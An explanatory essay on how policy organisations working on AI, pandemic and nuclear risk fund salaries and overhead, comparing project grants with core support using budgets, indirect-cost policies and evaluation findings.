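# Paying for salaries and running costs at policy organisations that work on existential risk

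## What these organisations do, what they spend and what kinds of grant they receive

An existential risk is a threat that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Advanced artificial intelligence, engineered pandemics and nuclear war get most of the attention, and a modest number of organisations try to change government policy on each. Their staff write reports, brief officials, run polls, comment on draft laws and talk to journalists. The organisations spend most of their money on staff, sell almost nothing, and depend on grants from foundations and wealthy individuals. Many of these grants pay for one named project and last about a year. Other funding then has to cover the director's salary, the accountant and the rent, and the organisations have to start fundraising again soon after they finish the previous round.

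Organisations working on AI risk have depended on donors since the field began. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, begin their history with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000, and the Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford a few years later. A small group of private donors funded the field's early work, and the sector has remained close to its major donors.

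### Think tanks, advocacy groups and university centres

Ulloa, Mendizabal and Terán (2025), in *State of the Sector Report 2025*, define a think tank broadly, as an organisation that does research and uses evidence-based argument to inform or influence policy. Of the think tanks in their worldwide directory, 67% are non-profits and 16% are university institutes. Nearly every organisation discussed here fits that definition, but a finer division is useful for questions of money, because different types have different costs and share them with different people.

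A research think tank produces analysis for decision-makers. For example, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) studies standards for AI systems, international governance, and control over the computing power that AI needs. Its fiscal sponsor, the established charity that takes legal responsibility for it, is Rethink Priorities, a Californian think tank. Rethink Priorities also runs IAPS's operations.

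An advocacy group starts from a position and tries to get governments to adopt it. In nuclear policy, the Arms Control Association in Washington has argued for treaties and limits on weapons since the 1970s. A university centre does research inside a larger institution that already has a payroll office, lawyers and buildings. In biosecurity, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in Baltimore works on epidemics and biological weapons. These categories overlap, since advocacy groups also commission research and think tanks lobby a little.

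### What the money buys

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) is an American advocacy group. Its staff brief members of Congress on the danger of losing control of advanced AI, poll the public on the subject and share the results with journalists and officials. It has published a breakdown of its base budget for 2026, which is $3.87 million. About 55%, or $2.1 million, pays core staff in senior leadership, policy and research, communications, and operations. Another 25%, a little under $1 million, pays for polling, research, events and convenings. The remaining 20%, around $770,000, covers legal and compliance work, office space, travel and operational infrastructure.

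Spending on staff matters even more than its size suggests, because much of what a donor pays for is the standing and contacts of particular people. An employee who leaves for a better-funded job takes a good part of that along. When AIPI's leaders describe their impact on Congress, for example, they cite testimony by the group's president, Mark Beall, a former director for AI policy at the Pentagon. The group's communications director joined after five years on Capitol Hill.

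AIPI plans to spend more than three times as much in 2026 as the $1.12 million it spent in 2025. Its leaders expect to cut back research, polling and educational work if they cannot raise the difference.

### Why they do not earn their own income

A consultancy would cover costs like these by charging clients. Policy groups have trouble doing so, mainly because people benefit from their work whether or not they pay for it. If a briefing helps bring about a rule that makes an engineered pandemic less likely, everyone is slightly safer, so nobody has much reason to be the one who pays. Economists call such a benefit a public good, and the standard remedy is for governments to fund it through taxes.

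Governments buy policy research, but in the US most of the money goes to the RAND Corporation. The Quincy Institute (2025), itself a Washington think tank, counted at least $1.49 billion that the US government had given directly to American think tanks since 2019. RAND, which works directly for the government, received $1.4 billion of it, leaving roughly $90 million for all the others. The legislators a group like AIPI most wants to reach are also used to getting their briefings free.

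Companies and defence ministries can pay for policy work, but their stake in the subject makes them problematic customers. A group that advises on regulating AI developers will find it awkward to depend on those developers for its payroll. IAPS accepts no funding from for-profit organisations and relies entirely on philanthropic organisations and individual donors. The AI Now Institute, which studies the technology industry, also takes no corporate donations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Intellectual Independence Policy* instead allows a broad range of funding and relies on written rules to protect the research.

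The closest thing to a test of whether donors influence think tanks comes from nuclear policy. *No such thing as a free donation?* examined the funding of 45 leading foreign-policy think tanks and found that effectively all of them took money from nuclear weapons contractors or from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence. It also drew on interviews with nine current or former analysts and four grant managers. Outright censorship seemed to be rare, but nearly all the analysts admitted to avoiding topics a donor would dislike. One interviewee described a think tank that went bankrupt after its biggest donor, a government, suddenly cancelled its funding, for reasons the interviewee believed were political.

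Thirteen interviews, some of them arranged through other interviewees, cannot show how often such things happen. The finding is also not specific to contracts, since much of the money in question came as donations, and foundations can have strong views too. It still makes the caution of groups like IAPS look reasonable, although that caution leaves them with fewer possible funders.

### What each kind of grant can pay for

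The remaining source of income is gifts, and the terms of a gift matter almost as much as its size. An organisation may spend a project grant only on the work named in the agreement. It may spend core support, which American funders usually call general operating support, on any part of its mission, including salaries, rent and administration. Unrestricted funds are all the money an organisation holds that no donor has tied to a purpose, including core support, small donations and bank interest. Indirect costs, or overhead, are costs that no single project causes, such as finance, legal work, management and office space.

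A project grant to AIPI for a series of opinion polls would pay for quite different lines in the 2026 budget than a grant of core support would.

| Budget line | Approximate amount | Project grant for polling | Core support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core staff | $2.1 million | Only the time staff spend on the polls | Any post |
| Polling, research, events and convenings | $970,000 | The polls, and any event the agreement names | Any of it |
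| Legal work, office, travel and infrastructure | $770,000 | Travel for the polls; a share of the rest if the donor allows for indirect costs | Any of it |

The last line of the table includes some direct project costs, such as a flight to present the polls, and omits some of AIPI's overhead. The chief operating officer's salary, for example, is in the staff line, but most of it is overhead because the job exists whether or not AIPI runs a poll. A donor who looks only at the rent will therefore underestimate the costs that a project leaves unpaid.

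A grant can be core support in substance even if it describes what the money will buy. For example, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended $2,916,898 to IAPS for staff salaries and other operational costs, including the development of its researchers. The Conversation's *What is unrestricted funding?* points out that donors may set light conditions of this sort, such as designating money for rent or leadership development, on gifts that most people would still call unrestricted.

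"General support" can also mean different things depending on which level of an organisation it is for. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists two awards to the charity SecureBio. One is $754,000 in general support for SecureBio itself. The other is $1.5 million in general support for SecureDNA, which is listed separately with SecureBio as the receiving charity. The people running SecureDNA can spend the second award as they choose, but SecureBio's director cannot use it to cover a shortfall in SecureBio's own budget. University centres are often in SecureDNA's position. The same list includes $311,000 in general support for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which the University of Oxford's development trust receives on the Initiative's behalf.

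Few think tanks rely mainly on core funding. According to On Think Tanks' *2026 State of the Sector Report* session summary, more than half of the organisations surveyed rely mostly or entirely on project grants, while 18% report mainly core funding. The Center for Global Development, a think tank on international development, says many philanthropic institutions are moving further towards smaller, project-based grants. American non-profits as a whole seem to be in a similar position. The Conversation cites an older estimate by the Center for Effective Philanthropy that only about 20% of their funding has any flexibility.

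Groups working on catastrophic risk may do better than that. The Survival and Flourishing Fund described virtually every award in its 2025 round as general support, either for an organisation or for a named team within one. This included AIPI's award of $1.635 million, which AIPI could spend on any line in the table. Even a group with plenty of core support, however, may not know how it will pay people next year.

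### Runway

Runway is the number of months an organisation can operate on the money it holds. AIPI reported a balance of about $1.8 million. Its 2026 budget would use about $322,000 a month, giving it a runway of five and a half months. At its 2025 rate of spending, the same balance would last more than nineteen months. The difference is due to the organisation's expansion, as each new hire shortens the time before it needs another grant.

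Strictly, the sum should count only money the organisation is free to spend. A balance made up of project grants may look healthy even when almost none of it is available for salaries in general.

Five and a half months of reserves is not unusual in the wider sector. On Think Tanks' *Reflections on the State of the Sector survey session* (2026) reports on 295 think tanks in 94 countries, of which 22% had no reserves and another 18% had less than three months of operating costs. In the English-speaking rich countries, 55% had more than six months. These figures cover every field of policy. They probably overstate the sector's reserves because think tanks that have already run out of money do not fill in surveys, as Stewart Nixon of the Malaysian think tank IDEAS, a panellist at the session, pointed out. Nixon also said that organisations trying to build twelve months of reserves often understaff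 their projects, which burns people out.

### Who gives the grants

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) profiles the main AI safety donors, several of which also fund work on other catastrophic risks.

- Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest; Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna finance most of it through their foundation, Good Ventures, and its staff usually find grantees through their own research.
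- The Survival and Flourishing Fund, or SFF, organises grant rounds in which part-time evaluators recommend how to spend money that comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, with Moskovitz joining as a second funder in 2026.
- Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs funds of its own, including one for frontier AI and one for nuclear weapons policy.
- Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, pays for work on AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between advanced AI systems.
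- The Astralis Foundation pools the money of more than a dozen donors, with a focus on AI safety and governance in Europe and Asia.
- The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes fast grants where timing matters.
- Lightcone Commons, which began in 2026, runs rounds similar to SFF's for several donors at once.
- The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in the AI company OpenAI, has a programme on what it calls AI resilience.

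For nuclear policy one should add the Carnegie Corporation of New York, an old general-purpose foundation with a long record in the field.

Of the AI funders listed here, Manifund marks only SFF and Lightcone Commons as open to general applications. The others mostly seek out grantees themselves or invite proposals on set themes. A policy group that their staff do not know of, or do not like, has few other funders it can apply to.

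These organisations do raise money, sometimes a lot of it, but salaries are hard to sustain because they must fund almost every post again every year or two, from donors who may refuse. Those donors may be right to refuse, since the same freedom lets them stop paying for work that achieves little. The effect on the payroll is the same whether or not the decision was sound.

Groups also risk running out of money while they wait for a decision. SFF's main round for 2026 closed to applicants on April 22, and the fund published its recommendations on September 30. A group that had AIPI's balance, spent at AIPI's planned rate and applied on the last day would have had little more than a week's money left when the recommendations came out. In practice, a sensible director would have stopped hiring long before then. SFF also makes quicker awards between rounds, called Speculation Grants. AIPI's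 $200,000 Speculation Grant would cover about nineteen days of its 2026 budget.

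## Why project grants often fall short of what a project costs

A policy group can lose money on a project grant even when the work goes to plan. The grant pays for the researchers' time and travel, and usually includes an allowance for indirect costs. If the allowance is smaller than the project's fair share of those costs, the group has to cover the difference from its unrestricted funds.

### Which costs belong to a project

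The MacArthur Foundation, a large American funder, separates three kinds of cost in its *Indirect Cost Policy* for project grants. Specific costs are those that would not exist without the project, such as the wages of people working on it. Shared costs, such as rent and internet access, benefit several projects. All other costs, such as bookkeeping, board meetings and fundraising, are indirect. MacArthur accepts specific and shared costs in the project budget, then adds a percentage for indirect costs.

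Grantees need a way to divide shared costs among projects. MacArthur suggests dividing most of them by staff time, and rent by floor space if a project has its own rooms. For example, if four of a think tank's ten employees work on a pandemic project, the project would cover 40% of the phone bill.

Other funders classify costs differently. The Ford Foundation's *FAQs increasing our indirect cost commitment* gives heat and electricity as examples of indirect costs, whereas MacArthur lets grantees include a share of their utilities in the project budget as a direct cost.

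Salaries can also be either direct or indirect costs. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Categorization of Typical Costs* (2019), a director who spends a day a week on the funded project can charge that day to the grant, but the time she spends managing the organisation is an indirect cost. The US government also has "no universal rule" for sorting such costs, according to its grant regulations in the eCFR. It mainly asks grantees to classify costs consistently, so that they don't charge it twice for the same thing. It normally treats administrative salaries as indirect, and makes an exception only if the work is integral to the grant, the grantee can identify who did it, and the grantee does not also recover the cost through its indirect rate.

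### The arithmetic of the shortfall

Let D be the direct costs of the work, r the true indirect rate (indirect costs divided by direct costs) and c the rate the funder allows. The full cost is D(1 + r) and the grant pays D(1 + c), so the shortfall is D(r − c). The shortfall as a share of full cost is (r − c)/(1 + r).

Suppose a think tank wins grants for projects with direct costs of $2 million. Its indirect costs are 30% of that, or $600,000, so the full cost is $2.6 million. Its funders allow only 10% for indirect costs, so the grants bring in $2.2 million. The shortfall is $400,000, about 15% of the full cost. To break even, the think tank needs roughly $1 of core support for every $5.50 of project grants.

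Winning more of these grants widens the gap. If the think tank doubles its project work on the same terms and its indirect costs double too, the gap doubles to $800,000. Some indirect costs are fixed, since an organisation doesn't need a second auditor for every new project, so r should fall a little as it grows. If $300,000 of the $600,000 is fixed and the rest rises in step with direct costs, doubling the work raises indirect costs to $900,000. The funders pay $400,000 of that, leaving a gap of $500,000. The gap still grows because each extra dollar of project work adds fifteen cents of indirect costs and brings in only ten cents to pay for them. For a group with a lot of spare administrative capacity, a new project could add less in indirect costs than even a low-overhead grant pays towards them, leaving some money for existing costs such as rent.

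How the funder classifies costs can matter as much as the cap. Suppose $250,000 of the original $600,000 in indirect costs is rent and utilities for project staff, and the funder agrees to treat it as direct. Direct costs rise to $2.25 million and indirect costs fall to $350,000. The 10% cap now allows $225,000 for indirect costs, so the gap falls from $400,000 to $125,000 although the think tank's spending hasn't changed.

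Applicants also need to check which costs an overhead limit is based on. Open Philanthropy's *Policy on Indirect Costs* sets its limit at 10% of direct costs, not of the whole grant. An applicant may ask for $100 in direct costs plus $10 in overhead. A $100 request that includes $10 in overhead breaks the limit, because $10 is about 11% of the remaining $90.

### The nonprofit starvation cycle

*The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle* (Gregory and Howard, 2009) explains why non-profits often don't ask for more money when grants don't cover their costs. The article is based on four American youth charities, interviews with other non-profits and funders, and earlier research. Gregory and Howard both worked with the Bridgespan Group, a consultancy for non-profits.

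The cycle begins with funders who underestimate what it costs to run an organisation. All four charities had government contracts, none of which allowed more than 15% for indirect costs, and foundations typically allowed 10% to 15%. Non-profits then feel pressure to conform to funders' expectations, because a charity that reports its true costs while its rivals do not may lose the grant.

The organisation responds by spending too little on administration and reporting less than it spends. The four charities reported overhead rates of 13% to 22%, but their actual rates were 17% to 35%. Funders conclude from the reported figures that low overhead is normal, and set their next allowances accordingly.

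The evidence for the misreporting is strong. Gregory and Howard cite a study of more than 220,000 American non-profits in which over a third reported no fundraising costs and one in eight reported no management expenses. A finance chief they interviewed knew of a similar organisation that assigned 70% of its finance director's time to programmes. It is harder to show that the cycle tightens over time, because that would require following the same organisations for years. Still, a think tank competing for project grants has the same reasons as a youth charity to understate its costs.

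Sometimes the allowance for indirect costs does not cover the cost of administering the grant. One of Bridgespan's clients added up the hours its staff spent on reporting for a government grant and found that administration used about 31% of the grant's value, although the funder had specified 13% for indirect costs.

### What indirect costs really come to

*Pay-What-It-Takes Philanthropy* (Eckhart Queenan, Etzel and Prasad, 2016) examined the financial records of 20 well-known non-profits with annual budgets from $2 million to $650 million. Indirect costs ranged from 21% to 89% of direct costs, with a median of 40%. The median was 63% for research laboratories and 25% for organisations providing services directly to people in the US.

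The 89% figure is a poor guide for a think tank because it comes from a biomedical laboratory that needed expensive buildings and biosafety equipment, while policy researchers mostly need office space. However, the consultants left out fundraising costs, which can be high for a group that has to reapply every year.

*Five Foundations Address the "Starvation Cycle"* (Eckhart Queenan, Silverman and Etzel, 2019) describes how the Ford, Hewlett, MacArthur, Open Society and Packard foundations paid outside finance firms to calculate the indirect-cost rates of 22 grantees. The rates ranged from 12% to 60%. On average, they were 17 percentage points higher than the rates the foundations had paid, and more than two and a half times as high. Those averages suggest that the foundations were paying about 11% towards indirect costs of about 28%, close to the figures for the hypothetical think tank above.

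These grantees volunteered, and organisations that feel underpaid may be more likely to do so. The range is also a reason not to assume that every grantee is losing money, since a 10% cap would barely affect a group with a true rate of 12%.

MacArthur had capped indirect costs at 15%, but 70% of its grantees reported higher rates. In setting a new figure, it wanted to know what grantees ought to spend as well as what they did spend. Summers and Gorra describe its consultants' method in *Linking Indirect Costs and Financial Health*. The consultants used tax filings to sort about 137,000 charities into 31 groups of similar organisations, then picked out the quarter of each group with the most months of reserves. The lowest indirect rate within the healthy range for all 31 groups was 29%, which MacArthur adopted.

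It is a better basis than a round number, but it is a bit less precise than it looks. An organisation's indirect rate was a statistically significant predictor of its later reserves in only 16 of the 31 groups. Rich organisations may also spend more on administration because they can afford to. The data come from the same tax forms on which non-profits misreport their overhead.

### What funders pay in 2026

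An organisation without a negotiated federal rate for indirect costs can charge most US agencies a default rate of up to 15% of its "modified total direct costs", which exclude some items such as equipment. MIT's *De Minimis Rate for Subawards* lists one exception, the National Institutes of Health, which went back to a 10% default on April 20, 2026.

MacArthur pays 29% for indirect costs on project grants. Ford pays at least 25%, up from 20% before 2023, and will consider more if the grantee can document a higher rate. The Hewlett Foundation's *Policy on Indirect Costs for Project or Program Grants* (2019) sets no minimum or maximum rate because Hewlett aims to pay the true cost.

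Funders closer to catastrophic risk tend to allow less for indirect costs on project grants. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits universities' indirect costs to 10% of direct costs, though it sets no rate for independent think tanks. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* also had a 10% limit. Grantable's *AI for Science & Safety Grants*, a listing for applicants, gives the same limit for the latest call from the Foresight Institute, which closed on October 31, 2026. The institute is a non-profit that funds work on AI safety and other emerging technologies.

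| Funder | Indirect rate on project grants | Unpaid per $100 of direct costs, if the true rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| US government default | Up to 15% | $15 or more |
| NIH default | Up to 10% | $20 or more |
| MacArthur Foundation | 29% | $1 |
| Ford Foundation | At least 25% | $5 or less |
| Coefficient Giving, universities | Up to 10% | $20 or more |
| Foresight Institute | Up to 10% | $20 or more |

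The table treats the true rate as fixed. This makes Ford look slightly better than it should compared with MacArthur, because MacArthur also pays a share of rent and utilities as project costs.

Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* lists typical grants of $30,000 to $100,000, so a typical grantee could spend at most about $2,700 to $9,100 on overhead. The institute's *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025) required grantees to supply an itemised budget and report on their progress twice a year. It also required overhead to support the funded activity directly, which, read literally, would rule out much of what an accountant or an office manager does.

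Low caps on indirect costs can also cause problems for university centres. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences has required an indirect cost rate of at least 15% on foundation grants since November 2025, according to Harvard FAS's *Indirect Costs*. If the funder's limit is lower, the faculty accepts the money only if the researchers recover the shortfall another way, such as by charging more costs directly to the grant.

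### Whether caps are a good idea

Funders have reasonable grounds for capping indirect costs. The staff who choose grantees usually know more about pandemics or AI than about non-profit accounting, and a flat rate means they don't have to audit every applicant. It also makes bids easier to compare and limits how much a badly run group can spend on overhead. The National Science Foundation (NSF), another large federal research funder, made a similar case for capping universities' indirect cost rate at 15% in *Indirect cost rate* (2025), citing less administration, consistent treatment and more money for research. NSF (2026) withdrew the policy effective September 1, 2026.

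A cap also lets a fixed budget pay for more direct work. A funder with $1 million can pay for about $870,000 of direct work at a 15% rate, but only about $775,000 at 29%. When MacArthur raised its rate without raising its total budget, it mostly responded by funding smaller projects. A donor who wants to prevent a catastrophe may reasonably prefer to fund more research if they doubt that a grantee's new human resources system will help.

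The human resources system still costs the same, so either somebody else pays for it, often a donor who gives core support, or the group does without. Save the Children USA, a charity far larger than any group discussed here, told Eckhart Queenan and colleagues that in 2014 it had used $12 million to $18 million of its own unrestricted money to cover indirect costs that its funders did not pay.

In defending a lower rate for indirect costs, NIH (2025) pointed out that universities readily accept foundation grants with little or no overhead. This seems like weak evidence that the grants cover the full cost of the work, because universities have other income to draw on, and a small think tank may accept a loss-making grant to make its next payroll. The Congressional Research Service's *NIH Indirect Costs Policy for Research Grants* reports another objection from university associations, which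 is that comparing headline rates is misleading because foundations and federal agencies classify costs differently.

A low overhead ratio does not show that an organisation is efficient. Gregory and Howard describe a youth network whose programme staff spent a quarter of their time collecting data by hand because its computer systems were so poor. Wages for programme staff normally count as direct costs, so the wasted time would have lowered the network's overhead ratio, and buying a decent database would have raised it.

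Caps are also fairly easy to get around. Bridgespan looked at ten grantees of one major foundation and found that seven had received extra money through work-arounds, such as relabelling indirect costs as direct ones. Groups with good connections and skilled accountants benefit most, which undermines the claim that a cap treats applicants alike.

A flat rate still makes sense for small grants. The outside verification that the five foundations paid for took about eight weeks and cost $21,000 per grantee, which is far too much for a $30,000 grant. For a think tank with $2 million of project work, the same cost would be about 1% of direct costs. The think tank could also use the result with several funders, and Ford accepts a documented rate for five years. Keeping a 10% cap for a group that size seems to be more a matter of habit than a sensible way to save money.

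### Buying overhead from a fiscal sponsor

Small groups can reduce their indirect costs by sharing them through a fiscal sponsor, as IAPS does with Rethink Priorities. Donors give to the sponsor, which holds the money, runs the payroll, files the tax returns and handles contracts. In return, sponsors generally take a percentage of the money that comes in, commonly 5% to 15%.

Paying a sponsor a percentage of income can be a good deal, because a three-person group can't easily hire an accountant for only a third of the week. A group that raises $500,000 a year would pay $50,000 at a 10% fee, probably less than the cost of employing one competent finance manager in Washington. The fee also rises and falls with income, so the group isn't left with a full-time salary to pay when a grant ends.

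Using a fiscal sponsor does not remove the cap on indirect costs. MacArthur expects grantees to pay the sponsor's fee out of the indirect part of the grant, which is manageable at its 29% rate. A project with $100,000 of direct costs receives $129,000, and after a 10% fee of $12,900, the group has $16,100 left for its own management and fundraising. Under a 10% cap, the same project receives $110,000. The sponsor's $11,000 fee exceeds the $10,000 allowance for indirect costs, so the group is $1,000 short before paying for any management or fundraising of its own.

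## Core support or project grants: the arguments and the evidence

Core support can cover shortfalls like these, but a donor with $500,000 for pandemic prevention may reasonably think it safer to fund a specific project than to let a director decide how to spend the money.

### The case for core support

Policy groups cannot choose when their best opportunities arise. A think tank that applies for a grant in January has to describe its next year of work, but in June a committee may start drafting a bill on AI, or a new virus may begin to spread. A director with core support can move staff to the new problem that day, while one with only project grants has to either ask each donor to change its agreement or take on the work without funding.

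The Ford Foundation's BUILD programme gave social justice groups flexible five-year grants. *Longitudinal evaluation of BUILD* (Dwyer-Voss, Bisiaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Mexican research group Fundar used its grant to support the parents of 43 students who disappeared in 2014, although it had never worked in that area. The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, an American civil rights organisation, had built up a reserve with the help of its grant. It kept its staff through the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, until other donations resumed in the summer of 2020.

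Donors can also loosen the restrictions on a project grant after making it. Bisiaux, Dwyer-Voss and colleagues (2022), in *BUILD Developmental Evaluation*, found that most of the BUILD grantees' other funders relaxed their rules during the pandemic, and a few turned restricted grants into unrestricted ones. But donors are much less likely to do the same for a three-week opportunity to influence a congressional committee, because they may not notice it as they all noticed the pandemic.

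A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the freedom might be worth. Suppose a grant for a report will do 10 units of good, and there is a 30% chance that, before work starts, an opening appears in which the same money would do 30 units. The project grant is worth 10 either way. Core support is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 16 if the group always picks the better use. If there is a probability q that the group spends the money on something worth only 4 units, the value of core support falls to 16(1 − q) + 4q, which is less than 10 once q exceeds 50%. With only a 10% chance of an opening, core support is worth at most 12, and the donor should prefer the project grant once q exceeds 25%. A donor can therefore tolerate more poor judgement in a less predictable field, where better openings are more likely to appear.

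Another argument for core support concerns staff. An adviser who spends two years getting to know a committee's staff while working on pandemics can use those contacts on later projects. Each project's donor receives only part of the benefit, so no single donor has much reason to pay for all the time spent building those contacts. Core support lets the organisation pay for the adviser as a long-term asset.

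This is an argument more for long grants than for unrestricted ones. A five-year project grant would keep the adviser in post, whereas a one-year core grant might not. People often confuse the two arguments because those who favour core support usually want it to last several years as well. BUILD's director, interviewed for Devex's *Ford Foundation puts the grantee in the driver's seat*, complained that project funding kept non-profits on a "treadmill of short-term thinking", which is partly about restrictions and partly about duration.

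The most contestable premise in the case for core support is that the organisation knows better than the donor where the next dollar should go. A director knows some things that a donor can't easily find out, such as which researcher is about to leave or which official has stopped returning calls. Donors also seem to misjudge what their grantees need. The Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Evolving Foundation Responses to a Sector in Crisis* (2026) used surveys from May 2026 to compare the non-financial help that foundations offered with the help that non-profit leaders said would be most useful. Help with AI and digital tools was one of the largest mismatches.

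A director needs to know what other organisations are doing, as well as their own, to spend the next dollar well. A donor who reads proposals from 30 groups may know that two others are already writing the report the director is planning. The director also needs to share the donor's priorities. If a nuclear policy donor gives core support to a think tank with a growing AI programme, the director may reasonably decide to spend the money on AI.

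### The case for project grants

A project agreement gives the donor specific commitments to check. If a group promised four briefings and a report by December, the donor can find out whether it delivered them, and can decline to renew if it did not. It is harder to tell whether a group has failed when the grant is for "general support for our mission". Foundation staff also have to explain their decisions to a board, and individual donors may want to know what their money paid for.

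A group can deliver the report it promised, and meet every other term of its agreement, without influencing policy or doing any good. Written reports to donors are also a rather weak source of information. When the Center for Effective Philanthropy asked non-profit leaders whether they could be completely honest with their foundation funders about their organisation's difficulties, only a minority of the 328 who answered believed they could. Fear of losing money was one of the most common reasons for holding back. This affects core grants too, but a project grantee with one deliverable and a renewal due soon has an especially good reason to describe the year as a success.

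Project grants can make good use of a donor's expertise, when the donor has it. A programme officer who has spent ten years on biosecurity may see that nobody is studying a particular weakness in synthetic DNA screening, and may know which group could do it. A project grant would pay for that study directly, while core support would waste her knowledge unless the group happened to have the same idea. Project grants also let a donor try out an unfamiliar group on something small.

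The other main argument for project grants is that they let donors avoid funding weak programmes. Policy organisations rarely do everything equally well, and a donor who admires a think tank's work on pandemics but thinks its work on nuclear weapons is poor would like to fund only the former. This is probably the strongest reason for restricting a grant, but the restriction gives donors less protection than it appears to.

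### One excellent programme and one poor one

Suppose a think tank has an excellent biosecurity programme and a poor nuclear programme. Its director likes both equally and would divide any new unrestricted money evenly between them. If a donor gives $500,000 in core support, $250,000 will go to the nuclear programme, which the donor thinks is poor.

The donor might instead restrict the whole $500,000 to biosecurity. But the think tank had already planned to spend $300,000 of its unrestricted funds on that programme. The director can now move $250,000 of those funds to the nuclear programme without breaking any agreement. Both programmes gain $250,000, just as they would have if the donor had given core support. Money that an organisation can move between budgets in this way is called fungible.

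How well a restriction to biosecurity works depends on U, the unrestricted money the director had already planned to spend on that programme. If she would have put a share s of an unrestricted gift G into biosecurity, then restricting the gift makes her want to move (1 − s)G of unrestricted money out of biosecurity. She can't move more than U, so the amount that moves to the other programme is the smaller of U and (1 − s)G.

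| Unrestricted money already planned for biosecurity | Extra spending on biosecurity | Extra spending on nuclear policy |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| $100,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| None | $500,000 | None |

Restrictions therefore most limit groups that have almost no unrestricted funds, which also find it hardest to pay their running costs. When a group has plenty of core support, restricting a grant to a project may have little effect on how the group spends its money overall.

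In a real organisation, the head of the biosecurity programme may feel that she raised the money and resist when the director takes away some of her old budget. A donor can also require the group to maintain its existing spending on the programme, although somebody then has to check the accounts and guess what the group would otherwise have spent. The full $250,000 is therefore an upper estimate of the leakage for a director with these preferences, and how close a real think tank comes to it probably depends on its internal politics.

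Core support also does better than it does in the table if the director can see that the nuclear programme is poor and is willing to close it, because all of the money then goes to biosecurity. Restrictions are most useful when the director can't tell which programme is weak, or can tell but doesn't want to dismiss colleagues.

Project grants can also keep weak programmes going. If another donor has paid for two more years of nuclear work, the director can't spend that money on pandemics even after she has lost faith in the nuclear team. She would have to persuade the donor to change the agreement or hand the money back, and either would mean admitting that the programme had failed. Restricting a grant protects the donor from the director's mistakes, but it also makes it harder for her to correct the donor's.

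A donor who finds one excellent programme and one poor one at the same organisation has options besides a project grant. She could offer core support on condition that the organisation closes the poor programme, or she could support the excellent team if it wanted to set up on its own. She might also decide that the organisation is still the best one available, despite its poor programme. In each case she would need to look at the whole organisation's budget, which is much of the work that a project grant seemed to let her avoid.

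### Who pays for new ideas

A donor can only restrict money to a project that somebody has already thought of. In a fundraising appeal, Rethink Priorities (2023), the think tank that sponsors IAPS, wrote that its largest funders were often interested only in work that had reached a certain maturity. It relied on unrestricted gifts from smaller donors to try out ideas, fail at some and develop others far enough to show they could work.

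Most of the examples are outside catastrophic risk. Rethink Priorities used unrestricted money and individual gifts to study whether invertebrates are sentient and to estimate how much weight the welfare of different species should get. It also ran three surveys about AI without institutional support, and had no such support for half the costs of its survey of people involved in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

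Some of the unfunded work was a public good. Rethink Priorities did much of its research on commission, and clients often let it publish the results but did not pay for the work of preparing them for publication. Rethink Priorities estimated that this would cost $1,000 to $10,000 per report, and its global health team alone had about 20 further unpublished reports. Preparing them used unrestricted funds and took staff time away from paid commissions.

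Rethink Priorities wanted at least $110,000 from donors giving less than $100,000 each, and had raised about $25,000 of it. These sums were small for an organisation of its size. It warned that without more money it might do more private work for clients and fewer projects of its own. A group that does this can stay in business but lose much of the independence that made it useful.

An appeal for donations is not neutral evidence, and large funders may have turned down some of these projects because they were not very good. Rethink Priorities acknowledged that it sometimes disagreed with its funders about which work was most valuable, and claimed only that it could plausibly be right. A funder with limited staff might reasonably pass over a speculative study of insect sentience.

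Still, if every large funder waits for a proof of concept, small donors have to pay for it. Large funders then benefit from the risks those donors take, and will see fewer mature proposals if they leave. Even a donor who strongly prefers project grants therefore has some interest in other donors providing core support.

### What the evaluations found

The closest comparison for policy research groups is the Think Tank Initiative, which Canada's International Development Research Centre ran from 2008 to 2019. It gave long-term core funding to think tanks in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Its evaluators generally credited the money with helping grantees to keep senior researchers and set their own agendas. However, the programme selected its grantees and had no strong comparison group of similar think tanks without the funding, so it might have picked good think tanks that would have improved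 anyway. Core funding may also help more in countries where the main alternative is consultancy for aid agencies than it does in Washington.

The Ford Foundation launched its BUILD programme in 2016. Grantees received general operating support and money to strengthen their organisations, for example by improving financial systems or training leaders. They could also attend workshops and get technical help. Ford commissioned two evaluations of the programme from the consultancy NIRAS.

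For the earlier evaluation, Bisiaux and colleagues surveyed all grantees in 2019 and again in 2021, and received 134 and 124 replies. They also interviewed grantees and their partners, and read grant reports and financial statements. Around 90% of grantees said that each of BUILD's three main features (flexibility, duration and the focus on institutional strengthening) had a large positive influence.

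Dwyer-Voss and colleagues followed the 289 organisations that had received their first BUILD grants between 2016 and 2019. Their median annual budget was about $2.3 million, similar to a mid-sized policy group's. The evaluators received 110 usable survey replies, a response rate of 38%, and interviewed 27 grantees. Most participants worked on human rights, the arts or community organising, but a few were policy research organisations, such as the Migration Policy Institute and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth.

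Grantees gave the programme more credit in 2024 than they had in 2021, but they also reported more problems.

| What grantees reported | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| BUILD contributed "to a large extent" to their ability to achieve their mission | 70% | 83% |
| BUILD helped them secure new funding | 70% | 76% |
| BUILD had no negative effects on their financial resilience | About 50% | 15% |
| Unclear future funding disrupted their planning | 25% | 38% |
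| Growth paid for by BUILD was not sustainable after the grant | 16% | 30% |

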